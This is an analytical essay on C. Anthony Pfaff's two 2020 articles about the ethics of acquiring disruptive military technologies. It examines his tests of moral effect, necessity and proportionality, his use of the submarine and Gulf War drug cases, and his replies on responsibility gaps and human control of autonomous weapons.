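# C. Anthony Pfaff on the ethics of acquiring disruptive military technologies (2020)

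## The two articles and what they mean by a disruptive technology

Military ethics mostly concerns when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. A smaller part concerns whether a state may acquire a technology in the first place. Acquisition here covers researching, developing, buying and fielding a weapon, drug or piece of software, but not using it in war.

In January 2020, C. Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel, published two articles on the ethics of acquiring disruptive military technologies. He was then a research professor at the US Army War College, working on military ethics and strategy. He has since co-written the college's *Trusting AI*, a study of how the Army can bring AI into its professional expertise. In June 2025 he was director of the college's Strategic Studies Institute and its press, according to NSI's *2025 SMA Conference Bio Booklet* (2025).

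The titles of the two articles differ by one word and a subtitle. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) appeared in the Texas National Security Review (hence "the TNSR article"). Pfaff asks under what conditions a state may risk the harm that comes with a technology that changes how wars are fought. His examples come from AI, cyber technologies and human enhancement, by which he means interventions in the body that raise a capability above normal human functioning. A neural implant therefore counts as an enhancement, but an exoskeleton that a soldier puts on does not.

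*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies: Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Weapons, and Decision Support Systems* (2020; "the PRISM article") appeared in PRISM, a journal of the National Defense University. It covers only military AI. Pfaff's main question is whether AI weapons are wrong in themselves, meaning impermissible in every use, as people consider chemical weapons to be. If they are, he writes, the only proper course for the United States is to work for an international ban. He concludes that they are not, though they create hazards that the military has to manage. Despite its title, the PRISM article is largely about use, and it treats acquisition mainly as one of the stages at which officials can reduce the hazards.

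### How the AI argument reached print

Pfaff had published parts of the AI argument before, in his essay *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems*, which the online journal The Strategy Bridge ran in the spring of 2019. The exact date is uncertain because the essay's web address has 4 March and Pfaff's repository page has 4 May. The essay makes a single argument, about whether a machine can respect the person it kills, and Pfaff later repeated it almost word for word in PRISM. The other worries he discusses in PRISM, such as soldiers trusting a machine too much, appear in the essay only in one footnote.

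One sentence also changed meaning between the two versions. In the essay, Pfaff writes that the philosopher Robert Sparrow "recognizes" that all use of autonomous systems breaks the relation between persons that respect requires. In PRISM the sentence reads "not all", which is clearly what Pfaff meant, since in both versions he goes on to describe uses that leave the relation intact.

A conference paper by Pfaff dates from the same months and already has the title of the PRISM article. It appears in the Simons Center's *Special Report* (2019), which collects sixteen papers from an ethics symposium held at Fort Leavenworth on 25 March 2019. In the TNSR article, Pfaff refers readers to this conference paper for "a more complete discussion of AI and its implications for moral autonomy". The PRISM article therefore belongs to a separate line of work, which the AI passages in the TNSR article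 draw on, and is not a shortened version of the TNSR article. Citations date the PRISM article to either 2019 or 2020 because PRISM's *Singularity* issue (2019) has 2019 on its cover, but the publisher posted the article online on 10 January 2020.

The War College confused the two articles in 2021, when Pfaff won a Madigan Award, the college's prize for faculty scholarship. Elena Patton's news story, *Dr. Anthony Pfaff examined new territory in ethics* (2021), names the PRISM article as the winner, with its full subtitle and the right publisher, but links to the TNSR article. Patton writes that in the winning essay Pfaff examined what disruption is, how to measure it, and which ethical considerations apply and when. The TNSR article covers these questions, whereas the PRISM article has one paragraph on disruption.

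Two weeks later Kerr (2021), in *Army War College faculty and researchers produce groundbreaking and innovative scholarship*, again paired the PRISM title with remarks by Pfaff on enhancement and cyber operations, neither of which is a subject of that article. The award, as announced, went to the PRISM article, but some of the description came from Pfaff himself, so the judges may have read a different text.

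### The terms both articles rely on

In both articles Pfaff starts from the just war tradition, which addresses when war is permissible and what soldiers may do in it. In the TNSR article he mostly follows the version in Michael Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars*. A state that goes to war needs a just cause, which Pfaff understands as a response to aggression, and it may fight only as a last resort, when it has no workable peaceful option. Walzer also requires a legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success and a war in proportion to its cause.

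Once fighting starts, further principles apply to both sides, whichever has the better cause. Discrimination requires soldiers to attack combatants and avoid harming noncombatants. The idea is that a soldier may kill an enemy because the enemy is a threat, so the permission ends when the enemy surrenders or is too badly injured to keep fighting. Necessity forbids a harmful act when an effective and less harmful alternative exists. Proportionality forbids an act that does more harm than good.

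Walzer uses the term "war convention" for the norms, laws, professional codes and customs by which people judge conduct in war, and Pfaff treats the just war tradition as one part of it. Pfaff concludes from the tradition's principles that any new technology that makes war more likely, less discriminate or less proportionate is "problematic, if not prohibited". But these principles cover only the start and conduct of wars. Acquiring a technology also affects a state's own soldiers and the society they come from, often years before any war, so Pfaff develops separate tests for acquisition.

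Pfaff defines the AI systems he discusses in nearly the same words in both articles. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. A decision-support system is software that helps people with complex decisions, such as how to plan an operation or its logistics.

In the TNSR article, Pfaff distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence using a scheme from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on machine morality. They rate every tool on two scales, one for autonomy and one for "ethical sensitivity", which is roughly how far its design takes account of possible harm. A hammer has neither. A rifle with a safety switch has some ethical sensitivity and no autonomy. A mechanical autopilot that limits how steeply an aircraft climbs, for the passengers' comfort, has a little of both, even though it uses no AI.

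### Disruption

Pfaff takes his account of disruption from Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen's example is the hard drive. Smaller drives held less data than larger ones, ran more slowly and cost more per megabyte, but they outsold the larger drives. They were light and rugged and used little power, which made small, cheap computers possible and opened a market far larger than the existing one of companies, governments and universities. Firms that stayed with the larger drives eventually went out of business.

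Pfaff calls a technology disruptive when it has some attribute that a group of users finds valuable in their particular circumstances, and their adoption of it forces everyone else to compete differently. It need not be new, complex or better than what it replaces. He contrasts this with stealth, which he argues only improves a quality that all aircraft have to some degree, though advanced combat aircraft may now need it. He also uses a comparison by T.X. Hammes, a writer on military technology. Better metallurgy, explosives, engines and radar made the battleship much more capable but did not change how it fought. The same advances transformed war in the air and at sea when applied to early aircraft, which were slow, lightly armed and short in range.

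Pfaff's recent examples are deliberately low-tech. The first is the September 2019 drone and cruise missile attack on Saudi oil facilities, which raised world oil prices by 20 percent. Houthi rebels in Yemen claimed responsibility, but evidence also pointed to Iranian proxies in Iraq, so the United States and its allies could not easily decide how to respond. He also cites Captagon, an amphetamine that the Islamic State gave its fighters, and a 2015 power cut in Turkey that left 40 million people without electricity. He points out that none of this technology was advanced and most of it was commercially available in some form. The Turkish case is weaker evidence than the other two because Pfaff relies on one article in the *Observer* for the claim that Iranian hackers caused the power cut.

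The PRISM article has much less on disruption, so the TNSR article is the better source for Pfaff's theory of it. In the PRISM article, Pfaff also writes that disruptive technologies change how actors compete, but he cites a critique of the concept by Erwin Danneels instead of citing Christensen, and his example is the damage the internet did to traditional news media.

Pfaff reports serious criticisms of Christensen's theory and credits an anonymous reviewer with the point. Christensen meant the theory to predict which innovations would succeed, but an investment fund he managed that relied on it was liquidated within a year. The historian Jill Lepore accused him of choosing cases that suited the theory and ignoring the rest. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh argued that other factors, including chance, also affect whether a technology is disruptive.

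Pfaff replies that he needs less from the theory than Christensen did. Christensen was advising firms on how to profit from disruption, and had to pick winners. Pfaff rejects the idea that disruption is worth pursuing for its own sake, and says he needs only to identify technologies likely enough to disrupt that officials should take additional measures when acquiring them.

This answer is reasonable for false alarms, because a needless ethical review does much less harm than a bad investment. It is less convincing for misses. Judging that a technology is likely to disrupt still requires prediction, and Pfaff himself says that the interaction between a technology and its users is difficult to foresee. The signs he describes, a new attribute and a group of users who value it, are clearest once people have begun to use the technology, which is after acquisition decisions are made. His account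 therefore probably works better as a reason for caution about new military technologies in general than as a way to identify the disruptive ones.

### The submarine

Pfaff's most fully developed historical case is the submarine. Its new attribute was the ability to move and shoot underwater. It was also slow, lightly armored, and no match for the large surface warships of the day, so navies first used it against unarmed merchant ships, which international law already forbade.

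British planners foresaw the submarine but wrongly put protecting dreadnoughts ahead of protecting merchant ships. Pfaff, drawing on a study by Gautam Mukunda, writes that the anti-submarine measures of the First Sea Lord, Sir John Jellicoe, worked so well that German submarines sank no British dreadnoughts in the First World War. But the submarines did so much damage to merchant shipping that Jellicoe had to resign.

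After the war Britain tried and failed to get submarine warfare banned. It then joined the United States in backing a narrower rule, which states signed in 1936 as a "Procès-Verbal" to the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The rule required any naval vessel, surface ship or submarine, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking the ship. To attract more signatures, the parties later allowed exceptions for merchant ships that sailed in a convoy, defended themselves or carried troops.

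The rule broke down in the next war, when Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without these precautions. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz partly on this ground, but did not count it in his sentence because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had admitted that the United States did largely the same in the Pacific. Pfaff thinks the case shows how military necessity puts pressure on an established norm. He also sees in it the "normative incoherency" that a new technology can bring, because the victors convicted a man of breaking a rule they had broken themselves.

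As submarines improved, they became able to take on warships, and together with naval aviation and missiles they helped make the battleship obsolete. Partly because navies now had military targets for submarines, their use of them moved closer to the older norms.

Pfaff infers that norms and technologies adjust to each other. States first applied the existing rule to submarines, with little effect. They then changed the rule by accepting attacks on defended merchant ships, which made some merchant seamen combatants, and by replacing the flat prohibition on attacking merchant ships with a duty to defend them. Finally, the technology developed in a way that made the older rule easier to keep.

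Pfaff calls a change revolutionary when users accept a new practice at the expense of the norm it violates, and he thinks the submarine did not cause such a change. If states had agreed that merchant ships were legitimate targets, he argues, they might have come to accept attacks on other defenseless targets too. They did not agree, which suggests to him that the norm against attacking the defenseless is resilient. Because great harm can occur before rules and technology adjust to each other, he concludes that states should have measures ready in advance.

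The history supports mutual adjustment better than it supports resilience. The ban on sinking merchant ships gave way in both world wars, the second time within a few years of the 1936 agreement. By Pfaff's account, practice later moved back toward the norm in good part because submarines had become able to sink warships, so navies had less reason to break the ban. There is no guarantee that another weapon will develop so favorably. This is also only one case, and Pfaff does not compare it with a technology whose use stayed at odds with the old rules.

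Pfaff also does not think this kind of adjustment is always for the better or always for the worse. He does not consider it wrong that long-range weapons displaced the chivalric norms of earlier warfare, because those norms had more to do with personal honor than with humanitarian concern. He compares the adjustment to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their moral beliefs until the beliefs fit together. He thinks this probably describes how people come to hold moral beliefs, but it does not tell them which beliefs they ought to hold.

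## Pfaff's tests for deciding whether to acquire a technology

In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff argues that rules for using weapons do not settle whether a state should acquire them. Those rules mostly concern what a state owes its adversaries. Even Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which deals directly with acquisition, only requires a state to check whether international law would forbid using a new weapon. Pfaff points out that the protocol contains little about what a state owes its own soldiers and citizens.

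Walzer lets a state set aside the rules of fighting in a "supreme emergency", when defeat is imminent and would be a grave harm, as a Nazi victory would have been. Pfaff does not extend this exception to acquisition decisions, since officials often make them long before a war, when a threat may be grave but is not imminent. These decisions are also hard to reverse, because other states adjust to a technology once it exists.

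Pfaff thinks refusing a technology can also be wrong, because citizens rely on the state for their defense and leaving them vulnerable is a moral failure. Officials may decide that a technology's moral drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but they may not ignore the question.

Pfaff builds his tests for acquiring a technology from the tests for using one. The technology must have an acceptable "moral effect", be necessary, and not be disproportionate. He widens each test to cover the disruption a technology causes as well as the people it injures. The tests are familiar, but soldiers normally apply them to a particular act against a known threat, while officials who acquire a technology often don't know how people will use it or against whom.

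### The four areas of concern

Drawing on Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, Pfaff sorts the possible harms into four areas: moral autonomy, justice, well-being and social disruption.

Moral autonomy is the ability to make one's own choices and answer for them. An enhancement might improve a soldier's chance of surviving the next battle but may cause illness years later. Even a soldier who is free to refuse it has only bad options, which Pfaff counts as a form of coercion. Under moral autonomy, he also includes the responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

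Justice covers the just war principles and the fair sharing of risk and reward among soldiers. One worry under the just war principles is that low-risk weapons make leaders readier to fight. On fairness among soldiers, Pfaff thinks enhancement could be unfair to those who receive it rather than to those who go without, because enhanced soldiers are more lethal and so more likely to see combat.

Well-being includes mental health and quality of life. Pfaff cites a study by Alaa Hijazi and colleagues that found both moral disengagement and intense guilt among drone operators, who kill without risk to themselves. A. Phillips and colleagues suggested that working hours and shift patterns harmed British operators at least as much as the violence they saw. If so, a military could reduce some of the damage by changing how it organizes the work, without giving up the technology.

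Social disruption covers the military's relations with society and the spread of military technology into civilian life. Pfaff's examples include the controversy over giving drone operators a medal that would rank above the Bronze Star. People honor soldiers partly for the danger they face, so a technology that removes the danger may change how society regards military service and who joins.

### Moral effect and the Gulf War waiver

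Moral effect is a technology's potential to conform to moral norms or violate them. International law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate, that are meant to cause unnecessary suffering, or that do widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. Pfaff regards such weapons as wrong in themselves. He adds that a state has a duty to its own soldiers, which he takes from Kant's principle that no one should treat people merely as means. He writes that governments and commanders should generally avoid deceiving or coercing soldiers when they introduce a technology.

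Pfaff's main case is pyridostigmine bromide, a drug that American troops took in the 1991 Gulf War to protect against nerve agents. Boyce (2009) recounts in *Waiver of Consent* that the Department of Defense asked the Food and Drug Administration in 1990 to let it give soldiers investigational drugs without their informed consent, and eventually got a waiver. The department argued that the drug was a military necessity, that it would benefit the soldiers, that obtaining consent was not feasible, and that there was no effective alternative.

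Doctors already used the drug safely for an autoimmune disease, but it had been tested too little on healthy people. The department said it had no time for more testing. Pfaff replies that the department had been stockpiling the drug since 1986 and had done nothing in those years to collect safety data. He also quotes Boyce's remark that "not feasible" actually meant "non-consent is not acceptable".

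No matter how early the department had started, researchers could not have tested directly whether the drug protected people. Boyce describes an ethical impasse that will last as long as it is morally unacceptable to expose human subjects to chemical agents. But researchers could have tested the drug's side effects on healthy volunteers without any nerve agent, so Pfaff's complaint about the lost years still holds.

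Pfaff does not think the greater good alone justifies overriding consent, because a government could then impose almost any harm on soldiers as long as it had a plausible story about who benefits. He gives more weight to compensation. Soldiers accept pay, education and other benefits in return for taking risks, so commanders may order them into danger. But soldiers accept the risk of being killed by the enemy, not by their own leaders.

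For the cases that remain, he borrows the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that it is fair to act without people's consent if doing so makes no one worse off and at least one person better off. Applbaum illustrates this with a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which an officer holding 20 prisoners tells a visitor, Jim, that he will kill them all unless Jim kills one. If Jim gives every prisoner an equal chance of being killed, each can see that Jim is acting partly for that prisoner's sake.

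Pfaff argues that the soldiers were in a similar position. No one knew in advance who would be exposed to nerve agent. Because the agent was deadly and the drug's expected side effects were much milder, taking the drug would have been rational for each of them. In the end, he writes, no soldiers were exposed, and some were worse off for having taken the drug, which later research associated with fatigue, headaches and cognitive problems. He concedes that the waiver applies the principle imperfectly, and notes that the department never fully provided the follow-up care it had agreed to.

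Jim's case matches the drug's less closely than Pfaff allows. Jim's victim would have died anyway, so Jim's choice leaves no one worse off, but a soldier who took the drug and was never exposed to nerve agent could well be worse off. Pfaff needs a weaker principle, which requires only that the drug improve everyone's prospects. Whether it did depends on how likely an attack was and how harmful the drug was, and the department had failed to find out how harmful it was.

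The waiver also raises a problem of deception, which Pfaff does not discuss. According to Government Executive's *Gulf War Drug Experiment* (1996), a Pentagon spokesman said the troops were deliberately kept uninformed because telling them might have revealed American defenses to Iraq. Applbaum's principle might excuse the lack of consent, but it is less clear that it excuses the secrecy. In *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*, Wolfendale and Clarke (2008) describe modern militaries as paternalistic organizations that will override consent to fulfill a duty of care. Pfaff argues similarly from the interests of the person who takes the drug, whereas the Pentagon's appeal to military necessity was partly about the mission.

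Pfaff allows one exception to the ban on weapons that are wrong in themselves. In the 1860s Russia acquired exploding bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, and its war minister thought it improper to use them on troops. At a conference in St. Petersburg in 1868, Russia used the bullets as leverage to get a ban on exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Pfaff infers that a state may sometimes develop a prohibited weapon to deter its use or get it banned, if other means have failed and the state works on controls at the same time. The case only partly supports this because, as he acknowledges, Russia had not developed the bullets to get them banned.

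### Necessity and sustainable alternatives

Pfaff reads Walzer as saying that a measure is necessary if it achieves a military aim with the least time, money and loss of life. Pfaff thinks this makes efficiency decisive and leaves out the harm done by breaking a norm. His example is giving pilots amphetamines to keep them alert. The drugs may be the most efficient way to fly a given number of sorties, but they are not necessary if the air force could fly as many by training more crews or moving its bases closer.

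Pfaff therefore requires officials to consider every sustainable alternative, meaning any option good enough to offset an adversary's advantage, even if it is not the most efficient. If such an option breaks no norms, they should choose it over a more efficient one that would break a norm.

Pfaff also concludes that a disruptive technology must both provide an advantage and prevent a disadvantage that an adversary would probably exploit. He draws this condition from Albert Einstein, who reportedly called his letter urging President Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb a great mistake, but one partly justified by the danger that the Germans would build it first. The Allies could defeat Germany by other means, but those means would have lost their effectiveness if Germany had got the bomb.

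How strict this test is depends on what counts as sustainable, and Pfaff's examples suggest different answers. In the amphetamine case, he expects the air force to pay for more crews or bases. But in the case of NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet forces, he says that a draft and higher defense spending were possible but probably "too costly to be worthwhile". Both judgments may be right, but he gives no measure of how much extra cost a state must bear to keep a norm, so a government that wants a technology can usually argue that the alternatives cost too much.

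### Proportionality when the effects are uncertain

No one can say exactly how many lives a military objective is worth, so Pfaff uses the proportionality test only to exclude what is clearly disproportionate. A person can tell that threatening divorce over what to have for dinner is disproportionate without knowing what a proportionate response would be.

For acquisition, the comparison has to cover more than a technology's first use. Pfaff accepts that the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan, though indiscriminate, were arguably proportionate if one compares only the lives lost with those an invasion would have taken. But introducing nuclear weapons could also be expected to lead to proliferation and an arms race, and the officials who discussed this at the time apparently discounted it.

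Pfaff sets three conditions. The intended outcome must not be disproportionate. Officials must consider harms they foresee but do not intend, however unlikely, and ask whether the technology would still have been worth acquiring if those harms occurred. They must also have controls ready for harms they cannot foresee. For example, the designers of the atomic bomb may not have foreseen the far more destructive fusion bomb. Pfaff would not blame them for that, but he would blame people who make no allowance for such failures of imagination.

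The second condition rests on work by the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, who argues that what a defender is aiming for matters to proportionality. Multiplying each possible harm by its probability leaves this out. Suppose one defender tries to kill an attacker, with a 5 percent chance of success, and another tries to break an attacker's finger, with a 5 percent chance of killing him by accident. By this calculation, the two acts are about equally proportionate because the risk of death is the same. Pfaff concludes that intended harm should count for more, whatever its likelihood, and that this should also increase the weight of unintended harm.

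The example does not support the last step. It gives a reason to treat intended harm differently from side effects, but no reason to ignore how likely the side effects are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* lists the view that intended harm is graver among the claims that opponents of consequentialism typically accept, but it also treats probability as relevant to whether force is necessary. If killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, killing seems necessary. If breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance, killing may not be necessary. Tomlin's later book, *Violence in Proportion*, returns to proportionality under uncertainty as one of several puzzles about limits on harm.

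Taken literally, Pfaff's condition would forbid too much. Imagine a technology that is certain to save 1,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 2,000. If the disaster happened, the technology would have done more harm than good, but it would be a mistake to refuse it for that reason. The same reasoning would count against refusal, since going without a technology might, however improbably, lead to conquest. Pfaff may only mean that officials should plan for unlikely harms and give them extra weight, which is closer to the wording of his closing list of measures. This is more sensible, but he does not say how much extra weight to give them. This reading also fits awkwardly with his defense of the Gulf War waiver, which depends on weighing likely benefits against likely harms.

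### The Turkish blackout

Pfaff illustrates disproportion with the power cut that blacked out much of Turkey on 31 March 2015. He treats it as an Iranian cyberattack in retaliation for Turkish criticism of Iran's support for the Houthis, although it was almost certainly not an attack. He argues that the blackout was disproportionate because the criticism did no comparable harm to Iranian civilians.

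The commentator Micah Halpern wrote the *Observer* article that Pfaff relies on. A few days earlier, Halpern had made the same claim on his blog in *Iran Cyber Attack Against Turkey* (2015), adding that airports and air traffic had stopped. By 6 April, almost two weeks before that post, the head of Turkey's state grid company had resigned and the energy minister had blamed the outage on human error and a technical fault, according to DW's *Turkish grid operator resigns* (2015). Sabotage had been a reasonable suspicion at first. Daily Sabah's *Iran allegedly behind nationwide power outage* (2015) quotes the Turkish prime minister as saying the government was considering every possibility, including a cyberattack.

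The fullest account is the *Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015*, which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, issued with the Turkish company in September 2015. Four major lines between eastern and western Turkey were out of service, three for construction and one for maintenance. All 16 banks of series capacitors, which help long lines carry more power stably, were also out of service. Hydroelectric plants in the east were sending about 4,700 megawatts west over the remaining lines. One line overloaded and disconnected, the parallel lines followed within two seconds, and the whole country was without power 12 seconds after the first failure.

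The investigators did not list a cyberattack among the main causes. They relied on data from the grid operators and did no audit of their own, but they put much of the blame on the Turkish company's own planning, so their account hardly looks like a cover story. They also calculated that the first line would have stayed connected if nearly all the capacitors had been in service. ENTSO-E reported that the blackout did not affect airport traffic, contrary to Halpern's description.

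Pfaff's moral point holds even as a hypothetical, since a state that cut power to 40 million people in response to criticism would be acting disproportionately. But he also uses the blackout as one of three examples of cheap technology that has already caused disruption, and that use requires his account of it to be true. He was writing more than four years after the investigators reported.

### The eight measures and the duty to acquire

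Pfaff turns the tests into eight measures for states that develop disruptive technologies:

1. Let soldiers consent as far as possible, without heavy costs for refusing. Where consent is impossible, make sure that no one is worse off and at least some are better off.
2. Put measures in place to manage proliferation when research begins.
3. Consider soldiers' well-being throughout acquisition, and test the effects on operators for every expected use.
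4. Watch how the technology shifts risk and reward, and rotate soldiers through assignments so that no one group bears most of the danger.
5. Manage the technology's transfer to civilian life, and do not let military research eliminate designs that would suit civilians better.
6. Consider all sustainable alternatives, not just the most efficient.
7. Count intended harm whatever its likelihood, and give more weight to harm that is foreseen but unintended.
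8. Develop norm-violating technologies only to get them banned or to deter their spread and use, and work for the ban or restriction at the same time.

He also argues that states sometimes have a duty to acquire a technology, and gives two conditions. One is that the disruption leads to morally better outcomes. States should develop AI, for example, if it can make war more humane and they can limit its bad effects so that some people are better off and no one is worse off. The other is that an adversary's possession of the technology would leave the state unable to protect its citizens' security and well-being, as when weapons of mass destruction let an adversary extort concessions. Pfaff doubts that Russia's 2007 cyber operations against Estonia were serious enough to justify developing a prohibited technology.

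Pfaff writes that both conditions "must hold", but his examples seem to treat each as enough on its own to create a duty, since a weapon of mass destruction could hardly meet the first. Few weapons could meet it if enemy soldiers count among the people who must not be worse off.

### Arms races and the pressure to develop

Two rivals can both pass the necessity test and end up worse off. Suppose either could build a new autonomous weapon, but neither has. Each would be at a disadvantage if only the other had it, so the test allows each to build it unless there is a sustainable alternative. Once both have it, neither has an advantage and both face its risks. Einstein's condition excludes a state that only wants superiority, but such a state can usually present its program as a precaution.

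Pfaff recognizes the danger and says that a state that develops such a technology must also work to prevent its proliferation and use. But by developing the technology, the state has already given its rival a reason to build it too. A better version of the test would treat a workable arms control agreement as a sustainable alternative and require a state to seriously pursue one before building the technology.

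The test could also take account of how the disadvantage arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and can then stop his attacker only by shooting him, and suggests the shooting probably fails the necessity requirement. The philosopher Jonas Haeg disagrees when the attacker is culpable, but thinks the defender's past choices matter when the attacker is not. Rivals in an arms race may both be acting out of fear, so a state that started the race should find it harder to justify its next weapon by pointing to its rival's response.

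Mistakes about rivals make the problem worse. Germany never built the bomb that Einstein feared, and Iran almost certainly did not cause the blackout in Turkey. A government that believed Iran was responsible could have cited the blackout as evidence of a disadvantage it needed to prevent.

It is also unclear whether Pfaff means the tests to rule out any technologies. Just before he sets them out, he writes that there is not much more to say about whether the United States should develop these technologies, because the pressure will be "overwhelming" as long as adversaries are willing to. If that settles whether to develop them, the tests only govern how. But pressure to develop a technology does not justify developing it, and he says elsewhere that a state may find a particular technology not worth its moral cost. The tests could therefore still exclude a particular drug or weapon, as they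 would exclude amphetamines where adding crews would be enough. However, none of his AI or cyber examples ends in a decision not to acquire the technology.

The measures have more effect on timing and preparation. Under the third measure, the Pentagon would have had to test pyridostigmine bromide on healthy people while it was stockpiling the drug in the years before the Gulf War.

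## Are AI weapons wrong in themselves? The objections and Pfaff's answers

A weapon that is wrong in itself fails Pfaff's test of moral effect, however useful it may be. In the PRISM article, he considers two reasons to think AI weapons are wrong in themselves. One is that machines can cause wrongful harm for which nobody is responsible. The other is that killing by machine fails to respect the person killed. He answers both mainly by describing how a military could use such weapons permissibly.

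### Harm that no one is responsible for

When an ordinary weapon kills the wrong person, investigators can in principle trace the harm to an operator who misused it, a manufacturer who built it badly, or a developer who designed it poorly. Pfaff thinks AI weakens this link because machines take over part of the decision and people often cannot tell why a complex machine did what it did. A neural network, for example, stores much of the information it uses in the strengths of its connections, which an operator cannot read like code.

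Pfaff's example of a machine taking over a decision comes from an interview with an Army colonel. Some American units in Iraq used a decision-support system that recommended convoy routes based on recorded attacks. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads, so no new attacks occurred there, and the software came to rate it as one of the safer ones. A convoy took the recommended road, and soldiers died in an attack. The software had apparently worked as designed. But a careful designer might have asked how the data would change once convoys avoided a road, so the case may show poor design more than a true responsibility gap.

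A machine that was itself a moral agent would close the gap, but Pfaff doubts that anyone can build one. Programmers would have to foresee every situation, or the machine would have to learn to read people's intentions and know which background facts matter. He borrows a case from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello in which soldiers looking for an insurgent burst into a room and see children running toward them with knives. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might know that the knives are ceremonial daggers and see that the children are playing. This difficulty shrinks as AI becomes more skilled. But Pfaff also argues that a machine, however skilled, manipulates symbols without understanding them or caring what they mean, so it cannot intend what it does.

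Harm can therefore occur even when the developer, the manufacturer and the operator have all done their jobs well. If nobody can be blamed for that harm, the laws of war may also weaken. Norms last because people hold one another to them, and Pfaff compares these laws to a rule about arriving at work on time, which stops working if nobody has to answer for being late. If machines let people escape blame for some violations, commanders have a reason to use machines more often and to blame them for human faults too. Eventually people might rarely apply the rules, even to human soldiers. On this view, a weapon could be discriminate and proportionate and still be unacceptable, because using it would destroy the rules that require those qualities.

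The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu draws the strictest conclusion, that the law should ban AI systems and punish those who deploy them. Liu compares them to child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to bring children into battle, however the children behave. In Pfaff's account of the argument, the crime lies partly in what the commander does to the children and partly in putting "irresponsible entities" on the battlefield. The second part applies to AI systems because they cannot be responsible either.

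The analogy supports Liu's argument only if an autonomous weapon is more like a child than a rifle. A rifle is not responsible for anything, yet nobody thinks carrying one is a crime for that reason. A child is different because a child makes choices that the commander does not control.

### Control and the four conditions

Pfaff first suggests that the gap may matter less than it seems, because states often fail to punish people who break the laws of war, and this hurts the norm as much as having nobody to punish. But he concedes that a state can remove whatever is stopping it from prosecuting someone, while if there is nobody to prosecute, the way forward "is not so clear".

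Pfaff's main answer is to restore human control, which raises the question of how much control is enough. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, wants operators to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort an attack. Pfaff objects that soldiers rarely have full awareness now, and that a soldier who has fired a rifle cannot stop the bullet. He finds it odd to ban future weapons for failing a standard that existing weapons also fail.

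The rifle shows that a weapon can be acceptable even if nobody can stop it after release. But a soldier with a rifle has already chosen where to aim, so the comparison does not show that a person may leave the choice of target to the weapon. Mines and fire-and-forget missiles are closer comparisons. The philosopher Nathan Wood uses them in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), where he argues that people can control a weapon through limits they set in advance. For example, if an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a tractor, its users can keep it away from farmland or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood assumes that the users act in good faith and understand the weapon's limitations.

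Pfaff wants to spread responsibility across everyone who develops, produces and uses an AI system. He sets four conditions for the Department of Defense:

1. Acquisition officials, designers, programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators must all do their jobs with the war convention in mind.
2. Commanders and operators must know what the machine is doing, and enough about how it works to understand how it will interpret instructions and produce its output.
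3. They must be able to prevent violations, either by authorizing every potentially harmful action or by monitoring the machine and stopping it.
4. If operators cannot intervene, commanders may use the system only where they can trust it to perform "at least as well as human soldiers".

Sharing responsibility among so many people could leave each with too little of it to matter. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) responds with the example of a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts check the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the death. Militaries can also close gaps in responsibility by redesigning jobs so that somebody has the missing duty.

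Miller would still prohibit weapons that no human can override, though Pfaff's fourth condition allows them. Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One answer is that an override is of little use when a weapon is out of radio contact or has to react faster than a person can, as when defending against an incoming missile.

Lukas Filler goes further than either, arguing in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology itself. He points out that a Navy captain who is asleep during a negligent collision still loses command, because authority carries liability. In his view, commanders do wrong if they use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave. He also warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence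 scores and layers of computation let leaders feel that an act of violence was technically authorized and not really their own.

These arguments close most of the gap. It is fair to blame a commander who launches a weapon that nobody understands. Blame is less clear when everyone tested carefully and took a reasonable risk, and a civilian died anyway. A navy can dismiss its captain in such a case, which shows that an institution can assign liability, but the captain may not deserve blame. The same is true of some deaths from artillery, so these cases are a weak reason to call AI weapons wrong in themselves. The worry that norms will die out is harder to dismiss, because if gaps come from institutional choices, an institution that benefits from a gap has a reason to leave it open.

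The fourth condition has a separate problem. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that no one can directly compare a machine's reliability with a human's. Even a rifle has no single level of reliability, since it may jam more often in a desert than in a forest, and less often for a marine who keeps the sand out. Wood would instead compare people using an autonomous weapon with people using ordinary weapons, for a given task and setting.

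Pfaff could accept this and reword his condition, but the new condition would be harder to apply to acquisition. Officials who buy a weapon do not yet know every crew that will use it or every place where those crews will fight, so they cannot tell from a test at the time of purchase whether the weapon meets the standard.

### The duty to one's own soldiers

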